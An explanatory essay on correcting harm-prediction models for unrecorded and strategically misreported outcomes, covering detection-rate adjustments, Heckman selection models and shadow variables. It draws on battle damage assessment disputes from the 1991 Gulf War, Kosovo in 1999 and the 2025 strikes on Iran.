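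Many methods assume that every harm is equally likely to be detected. If that were true, recorded rates would rank the kinds of site correctly, and dividing them by the detection rate would give the true harm rates. In the running example, detection rates differ so much between kinds of site that the recorded rates reverse the true ranking.

Even if the detection rate is constant, the analyst has to estimate it. Bekker and Davis list assumptions that would allow an estimate from the record itself. A 2008 method by Charles Elkan and Keith Noto relies on the strongest of these, that harmful and harmless actions never share the same recorded circumstances. The method fits a model to the recorded labels and averages its predictions over the recorded harms. If this assumption held, the prediction for a harmful action would equal its chance of detection. But at buildings in the running example,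 the model would predict 2% for every action. The method would therefore estimate the detection rate at 2%, which implies that every action at a building does harm.

A weaker assumption is that some recognisable group of actions is always harmful. Suppose acting at a full apartment block at night always does harm, and the record contains 5 harms from 50 such actions. The detection rate for this group is then 10%. That rate applies to other buildings only if harms there are equally likely to be recorded, which is doubtful because an apartment block with dozens of victims attracts more attention than a house with one.

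*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) shows what can happen when a model has to learn both rates at once. The two rates always appear multiplied together, so doubling one and halving the other, or swapping them, doesn't change how well the model fits. The researchers simulated 4,000 people, half of whom had a condition. Two features determined who had it, and two others determined how soon a doctor diagnosed it. Half of those with the condition had no diagnosis by the end of the study. A model that could use all four features for both rates had an average AUROC of 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. This was worse than the 0.81 scored by a plain logistic regression that made no correction and treated everyone without a diagnosis as healthy. When the researchers specified which two features governed diagnosis, the model that learned both rates scored 0.90, as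 good as a model trained on the true outcomes.

The researchers knew the right features because they had generated the data. The developer of a harm model would need to know something similar, for example that detection depends only on cloud cover and camera type. Also, as in the coma study, a high AUROC doesn't show that the predicted rates were correct.

Reporting dates can help if some harms are merely recorded late. Suppose that 24 building harms are recorded in the first month, 12 in the second and 6 in the third. If the number keeps halving, the total will approach 48, and a model of reporting delays could account for the reports still to come. It would not count the other 192 harms if nobody will ever report them. Weng and Engelhard explain that such models need follow-up long enough for new cases to stop appearing, so that people with no recorded case are truly negative. This assumption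 is reasonable for a disease that doctors will eventually diagnose, but not for deaths under rubble that nobody clears.

### Dividing by the detection rate

If someone can supply the detection rates from outside the record, the correction is easy. The analyst divides the reweighted totals by them:

| | Open ground | Buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded harms | 216 | 24 | 240 |
| Divided by propensity (0.9 and 0.3) | 240 | 80 | 320 |
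| Divided by detection rate (0.8 and 0.1) | 300 | 800 | 1,100 |

This recovers the true total. But each recorded harm at a building now stands for 1/(0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 33 harms, so a few more or fewer records change the estimate a lot. Even if the detection rates are exactly right, the standard error of the total is about 164, compared with 53 for a complete record.

A developer can build the same correction into training. Weng and Engelhard describe a method by Marthinus Du Plessis and colleagues that, when 10% of harms are detected, counts each recorded harm as ten harms and subtracts nine harmless actions. The 24 recorded harms at buildings then count as 240 harms, and subtracting 216 from the 1,176 "no harm" entries leaves 960 harmless actions, so the model learns the correct rate, 240/1,200 = 20%. The subtraction can make training unstable, and later versions prevent the estimated loss from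 falling below zero.

False alarms require a further adjustment. If a share f of harmless actions enters the record as harmful, and r and q are the recorded harm rate and the detection rate, the true harm rate is

(r − f) / (q − f)

With f = 1%, the recorded rate at buildings would be 2.8%. Dividing that by 10% would give 28%, while the formula gives (0.028 − 0.01)/(0.1 − 0.01) = 20%.

The correction depends on an accurate detection rate. If the operator estimated that rate from the 21 Afghan cases, where video detected civilian casualties in 2, the estimate would be 9.5%. This gives 840 building harms, close to the true 800. But the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 1% to 30%. At 30%, there would be about 260 building harms. At 1%, the formula gives more harms than the 4,000 proposed actions at buildings, so the upper limit is 4,000. The harm rate at buildings could therefore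 be anywhere from 7% to 100%, and the operator could not tell whether it is above or below a 10% threshold.

More known harms would narrow the range. If the record contained 10 of 100 harms known from elsewhere, the interval for the detection rate would be about 5% to 18%, and the estimate would range from 450 to 1,630. That would show that buildings fail the 10% threshold. The operator could find more of these harms through audits, or estimate the detection rate from the overlap between independent lists of harms.

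These intervals allow only for chance. The 21 Afghan cases were not a random sample, and the error from an unrepresentative sample can be as large. Suppose that half of the building harms are in collapsed buildings, where 2% are detected, and half are in standing ones, where 18% are detected. The overall detection rate is 10%. If standing buildings supply 80% of the known harms because investigators can enter them more easily, the estimated rate will be 14.8%. The corrected total for buildings would then be about 540 instead of 800. A larger sample with the same imbalance would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

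### Heckman's selection model

Sometimes nobody knows how many harms are missing, but something is known to affect whether an outcome reaches the record. The economist James Heckman developed a model in the 1970s that uses this information. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, set out its equations. The amount of harm is

Y = α + Xβ + V

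and the record contains Y if

Zγ + ε ≥ 0

X is the recorded circumstances, and Z is the variables that predict whether the outcome reaches the record. V and ε are unrecorded influences on the harm and on recording, and the model assumes that they have a joint normal distribution. If severe harms are less likely to reach the record, the covariance of V and ε, written σ, is negative. The average among recorded outcomes is

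α + Xβ + σ φ(Zγ)/Φ(Zγ)

where Φ(Zγ) is the chance that the outcome reaches the record and φ is the normal density. The last term is the bias, which grows as recording becomes rarer.

The analyst first fits a model of which outcomes are recorded, then calculates φ/Φ for each recorded case and adds it to the regression for harm. The coefficient on φ/Φ estimates σ. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) notes that a non-zero correlation between the two unrecorded influences indicates that outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR).

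Suppose a manager randomly assigns sites to two inspection teams. The first obtains damage figures for 90% of its sites, with an average of $4,610, and the second for 50%, with an average of $3,404. The ratio φ/Φ is 0.195 for the first team and 0.798 for the second, so σ is −1,206/0.603 = −2,000. The true average is therefore 4,610 + 2,000 × 0.195 = $5,000.

The answer depends on the assumed normal distribution. Extending a straight line through the two averages to 100% recording would give about $4,900, which is nearly the same. But if the teams had obtained figures for only 30% and 10% of their sites, with averages of $2,682 and $1,490, the normal model would again give $5,000, while the straight line would give about $6,850. The assumption therefore matters most when few outcomes are recorded, which is also when the correction is most needed.

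The choice of team affects whether a harm is recorded but not the harm itself. Economists call the use of such a variable an exclusion restriction. Without one, only the curvature of φ/Φ separates the bias from the ordinary effects of the circumstances. The ratio is nearly linear over much of its range, so the regression can hardly separate the two. *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) warns of this problem when both equations use the same predictors, and reports criticism that the model is not robust when its assumptions fail.

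Kim and Lee show that an analyst can sometimes correct the bias without the excluded variable or the normal distribution. Suppose sites 2 km and 10 km from a road have the same chance of an inspection report, because inspectors drive to the near ones and fly to the far ones. If the bias depends only on that chance, it is equal at both distances, and any difference in average recorded harm must come from distance itself. Their general method needs at least one continuous variable and a chance of recording that varies nonlinearly enough. It estimates how harm changes with circumstances, but not the intercept α, which it cannot separate from the bias. A developer could therefore learn that harm rises with distance, but not how much harm there is at any distance.

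Selection models can be tried out on HIV surveys, since some people refuse to take part. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* uses the interviewer's identity as the excluded variable. Some interviewers persuade more people to take a test, and survey organisers plausibly assign interviewers without regard to anyone's HIV status. In *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, 27% of the women who took a test were HIV positive, and a correction that assumed results were missing at random gave 28%. Selection models gave 33% to 39%, depending on the assumed joint distribution and on whether the excluded variable was the interviewer, a gift voucher or both. With the voucher and a normal distribution, the 95% interval was 23% to 42%.

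The models all indicate that the simple rate is too low, but results from other surveys are less consistent. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* applied selection models to surveys in seven African countries and found higher rates in several cases where standard corrections had changed little. Restricting the sample to people who had completed an interview changed the estimated size and direction of the bias. An auditor given a single figure from a Heckman model should ask for the results with other excluded variables and other assumed distributions.

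The model also requires the analyst to know which outcomes are missing. If missed harms are recorded as "no harm", the analyst learns less from comparing inspection teams. Suppose one team records harm at 2% of buildings and another at 4% of similar ones. The second team must detect twice the share of harms, but the shares could be 10% and 20%, or 50% and 100%. The comparison shows only that the true rate of harm is at least 4%.

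### Signals that arrive later

A shadow variable is a signal that depends on the harm but not on whether the harm reached the record. One possibility is an increase in admissions at the nearest hospital in the days after an action. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, study systems that act repeatedly, and use the situation at the next step as the shadow variable. They convert this signal into an estimate of the missing outcome with a bridge function, b, which satisfies

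E[b(S, A, S′) | R, S, A] = R

S is the circumstances, A the action, S′ the next situation and R the true outcome. Although b may be wrong for an individual case, its average over cases with the same circumstances, action and true outcome equals that outcome.

With two outcomes and two signals, the function consists of two numbers. Suppose that hospital admissions rise after 60% of harmful actions at buildings and 10% of harmless ones. Let b₁ be the value when they rise and b₀ the value when they don't. The average must be 1 for harmful actions and 0 for harmless ones:

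0.6 b₁ + 0.4 b₀ = 1
0.1 b₁ + 0.9 b₀ = 0

The solution is b₁ = 1.8 and b₀ = −0.2. Only the average of these values over all actions can be read as a harm rate, since neither lies between 0 and 1. If admissions rise after 20% of all building actions, the estimated harm rate is 0.2 × 1.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 20%. For the 1,200 building actions in the running example, this gives the correct 240 harms without an estimate of the detection rate.

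The method needs several conditions:

- **The signal must be unrelated to recording once the true outcome, circumstances and action are known.** This fails if assessors learn of harms from the hospital. Suppose that admissions had risen after 90% of the recorded harms but only 60% of all harms. The estimated harm rate would fall from 20% to 12.5%.
- **The signal must distinguish the outcomes.** If admissions rose after 12% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, the bridge values would be 45 and −5, and an error of one percentage point in the overall signal rate would change the estimated harm rate by 50 points. Wei and colleagues also show that a signal needs at least as many values as the outcome has. A yes-or-no signal can't distinguish none, one and several casualties.
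- **Every outcome must have some chance of reaching the record.** If crews never report a certain kind of harm, the analyst has no examples of the signal that follows it.

The method estimates the bridge function from cases with recorded outcomes and then applies it to the blanks. This breaks down when missed harms appear as "no harm". The 1,176 such entries for buildings are a mixture of 960 harmless actions and 216 missed harms, and admissions would rise after 19.2% of them. An analyst who took 19.2% as the rate for harmless actions would get an estimated harm rate of

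(0.2 − 0.192) / (0.6 − 0.192) = 2%

which is the uncorrected figure again. Treating every "no harm" entry as blank doesn't help, because the record would then contain no harmless actions at all.

The analyst therefore needs some actions that a thorough check has shown to be harmless. If none of the recorded harms are false alarms, the analyst can estimate the 60% from them and the 10% from the checked actions. A small number of checked actions gives only a rough estimate. If admissions rose after 10 of 100 checked harmless actions, the 95% interval for that rate would be about 5% to 18%, and the estimated harm rate would fall from about 27% at the low end of the interval to 6% at the high end.

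### How well the bridge function works

To evaluate a policy over several steps, Wei and colleagues use the bridge function to fill in missing outcomes and work backwards from the last step, adding the expected later outcomes at each step. The method still requires overlap. They tested it on simulated data in which poor outcomes were more likely to be missing. With eight steps, 512 sequences and a nonlinear reward, its mean squared error was about 0.01, while the best alternative's was more than 0.1 even with only 20% of outcomes missing. With a linear reward, the gap was smaller, and at 80% missing two simpler methods did about as well. The simulation was designed to satisfy the condition on recording, so the results do not show whether real signals meet it.

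They also used records of 13,943 intensive care patients with sepsis. The reward was the fall in a patient's SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, over four hours. These rewards were all known, so the researchers could delete some of them, mostly the bad ones, and compare the estimates with a reference based on the full data:

| Rewards deleted | Reference | Bridge function | Weighting by chance of recording | Ignoring deleted rewards |
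|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 |

The reference value changes with the share of missing rewards because the policy under evaluation lowers doses after a missing reward. The bridge function was the most accurate method at every level of missingness. With 80% of rewards missing, its estimate was more than twice the reference value, although Wei and colleagues describe it as close to the reference even when many rewards are missing. Its standard error was only 0.03, far too small to indicate an error of 2.66. All the methods made the treatment policy look better than it was.

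This test was also unusually easy because the researchers list the SOFA score among the variables that describe a patient's situation. One should therefore be able to recover the deleted reward almost exactly from the scores before and after a treatment. Hospital admissions would give a much less accurate estimate of casualties in a collapsed building.

Wang and colleagues deal with a different pattern, in which a patient leaves the study and all later data are missing, so the next situation can't serve as the signal. Their method estimates each patient's chance of staying, given the outcome, and gives more weight to remaining patients who resemble those who left. This estimate requires a shadow variable that the analyst chooses in advance. For patients discharged early from intensive care, they chose an earlier consciousness score, arguing that it helps predict a patient's present health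 but is unrelated to discharge once that health is known.

In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, with 500 patients and missing-not-at-random (MNAR) dropout, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the dropout contained the true value 90% of the time. With 1,000 patients, this coverage fell to 82% because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value. Weighting with the correct form of dropout model raised coverage to 94%. Wang and colleagues then created artificial dropout in real sepsis records. The estimated value of the doctors' existing policy was 1.08 with the complete data, 0.50 when dropout was ignored, and 0.99 with weighting.

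The weighting column in the sepsis table shows results for Wei and colleagues' adaptation of this method. Its poor results are not strong evidence against the original, which Wang and colleagues designed for patients who leave and do not return.

A system that loses all contact with a site after acting is closer to the dropout case. The analyst would need a shadow variable measured before the action, such as the number of residents. This could work if the number of residents affects the harm but, among sites with equal harm, doesn't affect the chance that the harm is recorded. It would fail if assessors looked harder for harm at sites with more residents.

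## Allowing for reports from people with a stake in them

The corrections for unrecorded harms assume steady recording rates, as if reports came from a camera that misses a known share of events. But people who write reports can change what they write in response to how analysts use it. An operator who expects a casualty report to ground the system may not write one, and a pilot who knows that analysts discount claims may claim more.

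Few reports of civilian harm get a thorough second check. Claims about destroyed tanks and missiles, the other side of battle damage assessment (BDA), provide better evidence of how people report when they have a stake in the result, because other agencies, journalists and the enemy also count these losses. Crews gain from reporting many destroyed targets and few civilian deaths, but the same people write both kinds of report, often about the same strike.

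### Error, interest and deception

A pilot at 15,000 feet may honestly mistake a truck for a tank. Another may see a near miss and report a kill. A third may accurately describe a direct hit on what looks like a tank but is a decoy made of logs. The three reports read alike, and only patterns across many reports can separate the causes of error.

| | Honest error | Interest of one's own side | Deception by an opponent |
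|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Often both ways | Towards the answer that benefits the reporter | Towards the answer that benefits the opponent |
| Where it concentrates | Bad weather, high altitude, poor sensors | Cases nobody else can check, and results just past a target or limit | Places the opponent expects people to watch |
| When rewards or rules change | Stays the same | Changes soon afterwards | Changes only if the opponent notices |
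| Neutral observers using the same sensor | Make similar errors | Disagree with the reporter | Fall for it too |

A stake in the outcome can also bias a report when the observer is honestly unsure what happened. Suppose a crew makes 100 attacks and sees 30 clear kills, 30 clear misses and 40 unclear results, of which 10 are kills. A neutral guess would be 40 kills in total. A crew that counts every unclear result as a kill would report 70, without lying about anything it saw clearly. A better camera would reduce this kind of exaggeration.

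### The discount on A-10 claims

In 1991 an American-led coalition bombed the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait for more than five weeks before sending in ground troops. Commanders wanted air attacks to destroy half of Iraq's tanks, armoured carriers and artillery first, so the date of the ground war depended partly on a count of wrecks. *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations* (Frostic, 1994) reports that the Army kept the count, although the air forces owned most of the means of checking it. Both had a stake in the count, because the aircrews wanted credit for what they had hit and the soldiers would have to fight whatever was left.

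The A-10 attack aircraft carried no gun camera. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways* recounts that Army intelligence officers at first accepted 75% of the kills its pilots claimed. CIA officials with access to satellite photographs complained that the claims were wildly off, and by the end of the war the Army counted only a third. A-10 pilots claimed 987 tanks over the campaign, which would count as 740 under the first rule and 329 under the last. Anyone who followed the daily totals without knowing about the change would have seen progress slow even if pilots were destroying tanks at the same rate.

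Neither account cites a survey as the basis for the one-third figure. General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, later recalled that an Army officer defended using A-10 reports by saying that the aircraft carried two people, when it carries only one. The Army gave no credit to the F-16, which flew more sorties against the Iraqi army than any other aircraft.

Frostic also describes the rule in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the Army credited a third of A-10 claims plus every kill that a photograph or a ground liaison officer confirmed. In another, it credited only a third of the kills that the liaison officer had already verified. If pilots claimed 300 kills and the officer verified 120, the first version would give 180 (the 120 verified kills plus a third of the other 180) and the second would give 40. A developer who inherits the total cannot undo the discount without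 knowing which version produced it.

Later evidence suggests that even the discounted totals were too high. Before the ground war, the military estimated that air attacks had destroyed 388 tanks in three Republican Guard divisions. A House Armed Services Committee study, using aerial photographs from U-2 aircraft, found this estimate 100% to 134% too high, which puts the true number between 166 and 194. The 388 appears to be the figure after discounting, since the Army table that Frostic reproduces gives 178, 98 and 112 for the same divisions, which add up to the same total. The estimate was therefore too high even though it left out any tanks destroyed by F-16s and other uncredited aircraft.

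The House study is stronger evidence against the Army's decision to credit half of the F-111Fs' claims than against its decision to credit one-third of the A-10s'. A-10s mostly attacked front-line divisions, and other aircraft, including F-111Fs with laser-guided bombs, attacked the Republican Guard more often than A-10s did. The study therefore does not settle whether one-third was right for the A-10.

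Rival agencies were little help at the time. In mid-February the Defense Intelligence Agency put the damage to one Republican Guard division at two thirds of the Army's figure. A week later the CIA told the president that it could confirm only one-eighth of the kills the Army claimed. An unconfirmed kill can still be real, because a guided weapon may leave only a small entry hole in a tank, which is hard to see in an overhead photograph. The true number was probably between the Army's and the CIA's, but nobody could have found it by averaging them.

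The count also affected which units the aircraft bombed next. On 12 February General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, ordered crews not to bomb units assessed at below half strength. An inflated claim could then take a division off the target list while most of its tanks still worked, and no later attack would expose the mistake.

### Patriot and the meaning of a success

TIME's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that Schwarzkopf once claimed 33 successes in 33 attempts for the Patriot missiles that defended Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scuds, and President Bush claimed 41 in 42. Under questioning from Congress, the Army cut its own claims from more than 80% to 70% in Saudi Arabia and from 50% to 40% in Israel. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service testified that the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only one warhead kill.

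Hildreth's figure reflects only what the data could prove, so it does not mean that the other Patriots failed. The independent analysts held that nobody could determine how many of the 47 threatening Scuds the Patriots had destroyed. Part of the gap comes from how an intercept is defined, since an interceptor can hit a Scud's body, or burst beside it, and leave the warhead to fall on the city. The outcome that matters for a harm model is whether the warhead was destroyed, and discounting a count of intercepts by some percentage would not give the number of destroyed warheads.

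The Army's review lowered its figures by about ten percentage points, while outside critics disputed nearly all of them. When an organisation reviews its own claim, a modest downward revision is weak evidence that the new figure is right.

### Four counts of tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop Serbian attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. Four counts of the tanks hit in Kosovo followed, and each required different proof:

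| Count | Tanks | Proof required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | Not stated | The chart did not specify whether items were destroyed, damaged or only attacked |
| Serbian army, June 1999 | 13 | A general's word | The general had reason to hide losses |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | A pilot's report and at least one other source | The other source could be weak |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | A wreck still on the ground in July 1999 | The Serbs could have removed or repaired damaged tanks |

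Different definitions explain some of the spread. The Pentagon and NATO figures include self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. According to Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), *Newsweek* took its 14 from the draft report of a NATO team that searched the strike sites, and that team also found 12 destroyed self-propelled guns. The comparable ground figure is therefore 26. NATO also counted strikes that hit what appeared to be a valid target, which is a lower standard than destruction.

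NATO's assessors began with 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent gives their breakdown: 26 wrecks, 67 strikes validated by multiple sources, 19 duplicates, 60 strikes they could not confirm and nine decoys. The wrecks and validated strikes make up the 93. Air Force Magazine says tanks were "probably successfully struck" in what seem to be the same 60 unconfirmed cases. The dispute is mostly about the 67 validated strikes for which nobody found a wreck.

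John Barry of *Newsweek* and Stephen Aubin, a defender of NATO's count, argued about NATO's validated strikes in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000). They agree that 55% of these strikes, on targets of all kinds, had only one source besides the pilot. Barry adds that in just over four in ten of those cases, that source was a flash that an infrared satellite detected, so more than a fifth of all validated strikes rested on a pilot's report and a flash. Aubin replies that the second source in the 55% was strong enough to remove all doubt.

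If Barry is right about the flashes, they should have counted for very little. A bomb flashes whether it lands on a tank, a decoy or an empty field. Suppose a pilot's claim is 50% likely to be true, and the satellite detects 95% of bombs wherever they land. After a detected flash, the claim is still 50% likely to be true. Now suppose a photograph would show wreckage after 60% of real kills and 5% of false ones. Finding wreckage would raise the probability to

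(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 92%

A rule that counts sources treats the flash and the photograph as equals.

### Missing wrecks and false tanks

NATO explained the missing wrecks by saying that the Serbs had towed them away. Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) notes that the survey team started in early July, up to three months after some strikes, and reports that the Serbs used about a hundred heavy transporters. Its author, Rebecca Grant, had been an Air Force consultant on the campaign. *Disjointed War*, a study that RAND prepared for the Army, says instead that the Yugoslav forces had few heavy transporters and were unlikely to have risked air attack to recover useless vehicles. RAND and Barry report that the survey team found no drag marks, but the general in charge of NATO's assessment had told the press that scars in the earth were clearly visible.

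In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019), a pilot, describes visiting six of his own strike sites in 2010. At one, two local men who had fought against the Serbs confirmed that his missile had destroyed a self-propelled gun, and said that the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had later towed away other damaged vehicles. Witnesses generally confirmed the strikes in which he had identified the target by sight. They did not confirm a strike in which he had inferred that a long metal building held armour because muddy tracks led to it from earthworks. The witnesses were recalling events from eleven years earlier, and he chose the sites partly because they were near major roads, where towing is easiest. Their accounts show that some vehicles were removed, but give little idea how often this happened.

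Yugoslavia's own arms-control declarations show 1,025 tanks before the war and 1,016 after it. The loss of nine is smaller than the 13 its general had admitted. RAND treats these declarations cautiously, because a government can misreport them and inventories change for other reasons. If the army repaired or replaced a tank that had been hit, the declarations would not show that loss either.

Decoys are another source of error, and a second camera may not correct it. The Serbs built false tanks from black logs and old lorry wheels, and The Independent reports that these looked real from the air and took many more hits than the real ones. NATO identified only nine decoys among the 181 tank reports, and 25 among its 1,102 validated strikes on all targets. If the newspaper is right, NATO must have recorded most of the decoys that pilots hit as unconfirmed strikes or as tanks. The number of decoys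 an assessor recognises is therefore a minimum for the number hit.

Decoys do more damage in training data than in a count of destroyed targets. A model trained on a false "tank destroyed" label will search for similar targets, and an opponent who notices this will build more decoys. An opponent can also distort reports of civilian harm in either direction, by hiding civilian deaths at a military site or by presenting dead fighters as civilians.

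Some of the evidence that could have narrowed the dispute was never collected. RAND notes that nobody counted the equipment as it left Kosovo, and Haun complains that peacekeepers hauled away abandoned vehicles without a proper forensic examination. Much of what NATO did collect was classified. RAND concludes that the extent of the damage remains uncertain but that the strikes probably destroyed few vehicles outright. Some bombs may have missed, and others may have done damage that crews could repair on the spot. NATO could therefore have struck about 93 tanks and destroyed about 26. Anyone building a harm model would need to specify whether it predicts tanks struck or tanks destroyed.

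### Iran in 2025 and the price of an unwelcome estimate

On 22 June 2025 the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Within hours President Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. Two days later CNN reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated, in a preliminary assessment, that the strikes set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months.

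The administration answered, correctly, that the agency had low confidence in its assessment. The White House press secretary also argued that everyone knew what happened when fourteen such bombs landed on their targets. The press secretary was using a prediction made before the strike as evidence of its result. A harm model trained on outcomes obtained this way would be learning from its own forecasts.

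Other estimates soon followed. The CIA's director said new intelligence showed that several key facilities had been destroyed and would take years to rebuild. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman put the setback at one to two years, and later that month NBC News reported an assessment that only one of the three sites was mostly destroyed. Iran's foreign ministry called its installations badly damaged, while its supreme leader said the Americans had achieved nothing significant. Iran had reasons to exaggerate the damage, since doing so might discourage another attack, and reasons to minimise it. The estimates also measured different things, since a country can lose its enrichment halls and keep the uranium it has already enriched.

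In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Associated Press linked the dismissal to the assessment that had angered Trump. Officials cited a loss of confidence and gave no detailed reason, so the public record does not establish the cause. Other assessors could still reasonably conclude that they might lose their jobs over an unwelcome estimate.

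Pressure of this kind changes how much a report is worth. Suppose half of all strikes succeed and honest assessors are right 80% of the time, whatever the result. A report of success is then 80% likely to be true. Now suppose that, under pressure, assessors turn 40% of their findings of failure into reports of success. The probability that a reported success is real falls to

(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 63%

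A report of failure is still 80% likely to be right, because nobody has a reason to invent one. An analyst should therefore give more weight to reports that go against the reporter's interest. The same reasoning supports the running example's assumption of no false alarms, since an operator seldom gains by admitting a harm that did not happen.

### Why a fixed discount stops working

Suppose pilots destroy 30 tanks and claim 90. An assessor who divides the claims by three gets the right total. Once the pilots know the rule, they may claim 150 for the same 30 kills, and the assessor credits 50. Dividing by five corrects the total until the claims rise again, but a squadron that honestly claims its 30 kills would then get credit for only six. The discount hurts honest reporters most and gives them a reason to stop reporting honestly.

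Exaggeration would do no harm if everyone exaggerated by the same known factor, but in practice people differ. If two squadrons each destroy 30 tanks but claim 60 and 240, dividing the claims by five gives the correct total of 60 but credits the first squadron with 12 and the second with 48. A model trained on those figures would learn that the second squadron's methods were four times as effective.

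The published accounts of the Gulf War don't show that A-10 pilots raised their claims in response to the discount, and the pilots had little time to do so in a six-week war. The risk of inflated claims is greater for a system that runs for years under a discount rule its operators know.

The same thing can happen in reverse with a correction for missed harms. In the running example, the record contains 24 harms at buildings, and the analyst multiplies by ten to get 240. Operators who find out that each reported harm counts as ten have a stronger reason not to report. If they report only half as many, the corrected total drops to 120 and the estimated harm rate at buildings falls from 20% to 10%, which is the threshold for acting there. If they reported any fewer, buildings would pass.

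### When silence is bad news

If operators withhold bad reports, an analyst might treat every missing report as a bad one. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued for this in 1981, in work on sellers who know the quality of their goods. In their models, a seller can keep quiet but cannot lie, because buyers can verify whatever the seller discloses.

Suppose each unit has caused 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 harms, with each number equally likely, and can either prove its number or say nothing. Every unit wants its commander to believe its number is low. If all of them kept quiet, the commander would assume the average, 2, so units with 0 or 1 would do better by proving their numbers. The remaining silent units would then average 3, so those with 2 would prove theirs too. That would raise the average to 3.5, and those with 3 would do the same. Only units with 4 harms would still keep quiet,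 so the commander would be right to assume that a silent unit had caused 4.

The argument collapses if some units have nothing to disclose. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Suppose half the units have no evidence because their cameras failed, and the commander can't tell which. A silent unit may now be an innocent one, so the process stops early. Units with 0, 1 or 2 harms prove their numbers, while those with 3 or 4 hide among the units without evidence. The average number of harms among all silent units is

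(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7/5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 2.43

If only 5% of units lacked evidence, the figure would be 3.58, and only units with 4 harms would gain by hiding.

Both kinds of silence occur in military records. Crews can withhold video, but the civilian casualty cells also lost access to video for ordinary administrative reasons. Armed forces keep satellite images secret even when they are excellent, so the fact that NATO did not publish its images in Kosovo did not show that they were unconvincing. Silence is informative only if the analyst can establish that the reporter had something to report. An automatic log showing that a camera was working and saved a file would establish this without revealing the footage.

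Units can also avoid having evidence of harm by not looking for it. Recording a missing report as "no harm" rewards them for this, because a check can only make their figures worse. Assuming the worst about every unit that doesn't report removes that reward, but also penalises those whose equipment really failed.

### Withheld fields and corrupted labels

People can also influence a harm model through the circumstances they report. Suppose the model predicts a harm rate of 2% plus 0.2 percentage points for each nearby resident, and replaces a missing number with the average, which is 20. An operator at a site with 60 residents would get a prediction of 14% by entering the number and 6% by leaving it blank. If actions are approved when the prediction is below 10%, the operator gets approval by leaving it blank.

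Anilesh Krishnaswamy and colleagues study this problem in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2021). They point out that the classifier determines which data go missing, because it gives people a reason to hide them. Ordinary methods for filling blanks, fitted to old records, therefore fail once people know the new rule. One remedy they propose is a modified logistic regression in which nobody can improve their result by dropping a feature. Here the developer could treat a blank as the highest plausible number, say 100 residents, which gives a prediction of 22%. The system would then refuse sites where nobody knows the number, which may be the right decision anyway. The remedy assumes that operators can omit a number but not invent one, so someone has to be able to check what they enter.

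False outcomes are harder to deal with. Much of the theory assumes that a dishonest party can corrupt only a limited share of the data, η. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that, if the corrupted examples can be arbitrary, no method can guarantee an error rate below

η / (1 − η)

With η = 5%, the guaranteed limit on the error rate is 5.3%. That is hardly better than always predicting "no harm", which would be wrong 7.7% of the time in the running example because only 7.7% of actions do harm.

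A low limit on false entries across the whole record can also allow a high share of them at one kind of site. The 270 missed harms are only 4.1% of the 6,600 entries, so the record satisfies a 5% limit. But 216 of them are at buildings, where they make 18% of the entries false. An auditor who knew only that someone could have changed up to 330 entries from "harm" to "no harm" could conclude only that the number of harms at buildings was between 24 and 354. An auditor should therefore ask for a separate limit for each kind of site.

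Thodoris Lykouris and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to systems that learn while acting, and showed that the extra loss has to grow only in proportion to the total amount of corruption. This is reassuring if the false reports come in a single burst. But if 18% of the entries at buildings are false in every round, the total corruption keeps growing, and so does the limit on the extra loss.

These methods work best when most reporters are honest. Suppose a manager assigns similar buildings at random to eleven inspection teams. Eight teams each record harm at 18% to 22% of their buildings, and three dishonest teams record none. The average would be about 14.5%, but the median would be about 19%. In the Gulf War and Kosovo, nearly all the pilots had the same interest in a high count, so the median of their claims would also have been inflated.

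### Remedies that hold up

Ground inspection by people with no stake in the answer would have helped the most in Kosovo, if they had arrived within days. Even the late survey established that the count was at least 26, which no reanalysis of pilots' reports could have done. It could not establish a maximum, because a tank missing by July might have been towed away, repaired or never hit.

A second source is useful only if it could have contradicted the first. Before accepting one, an assessor should ask what that source would have shown if the claim were false. This test rules out the satellite flash and allows photographs of wreckage, but a decoy could still fool both the pilot and the photographer.

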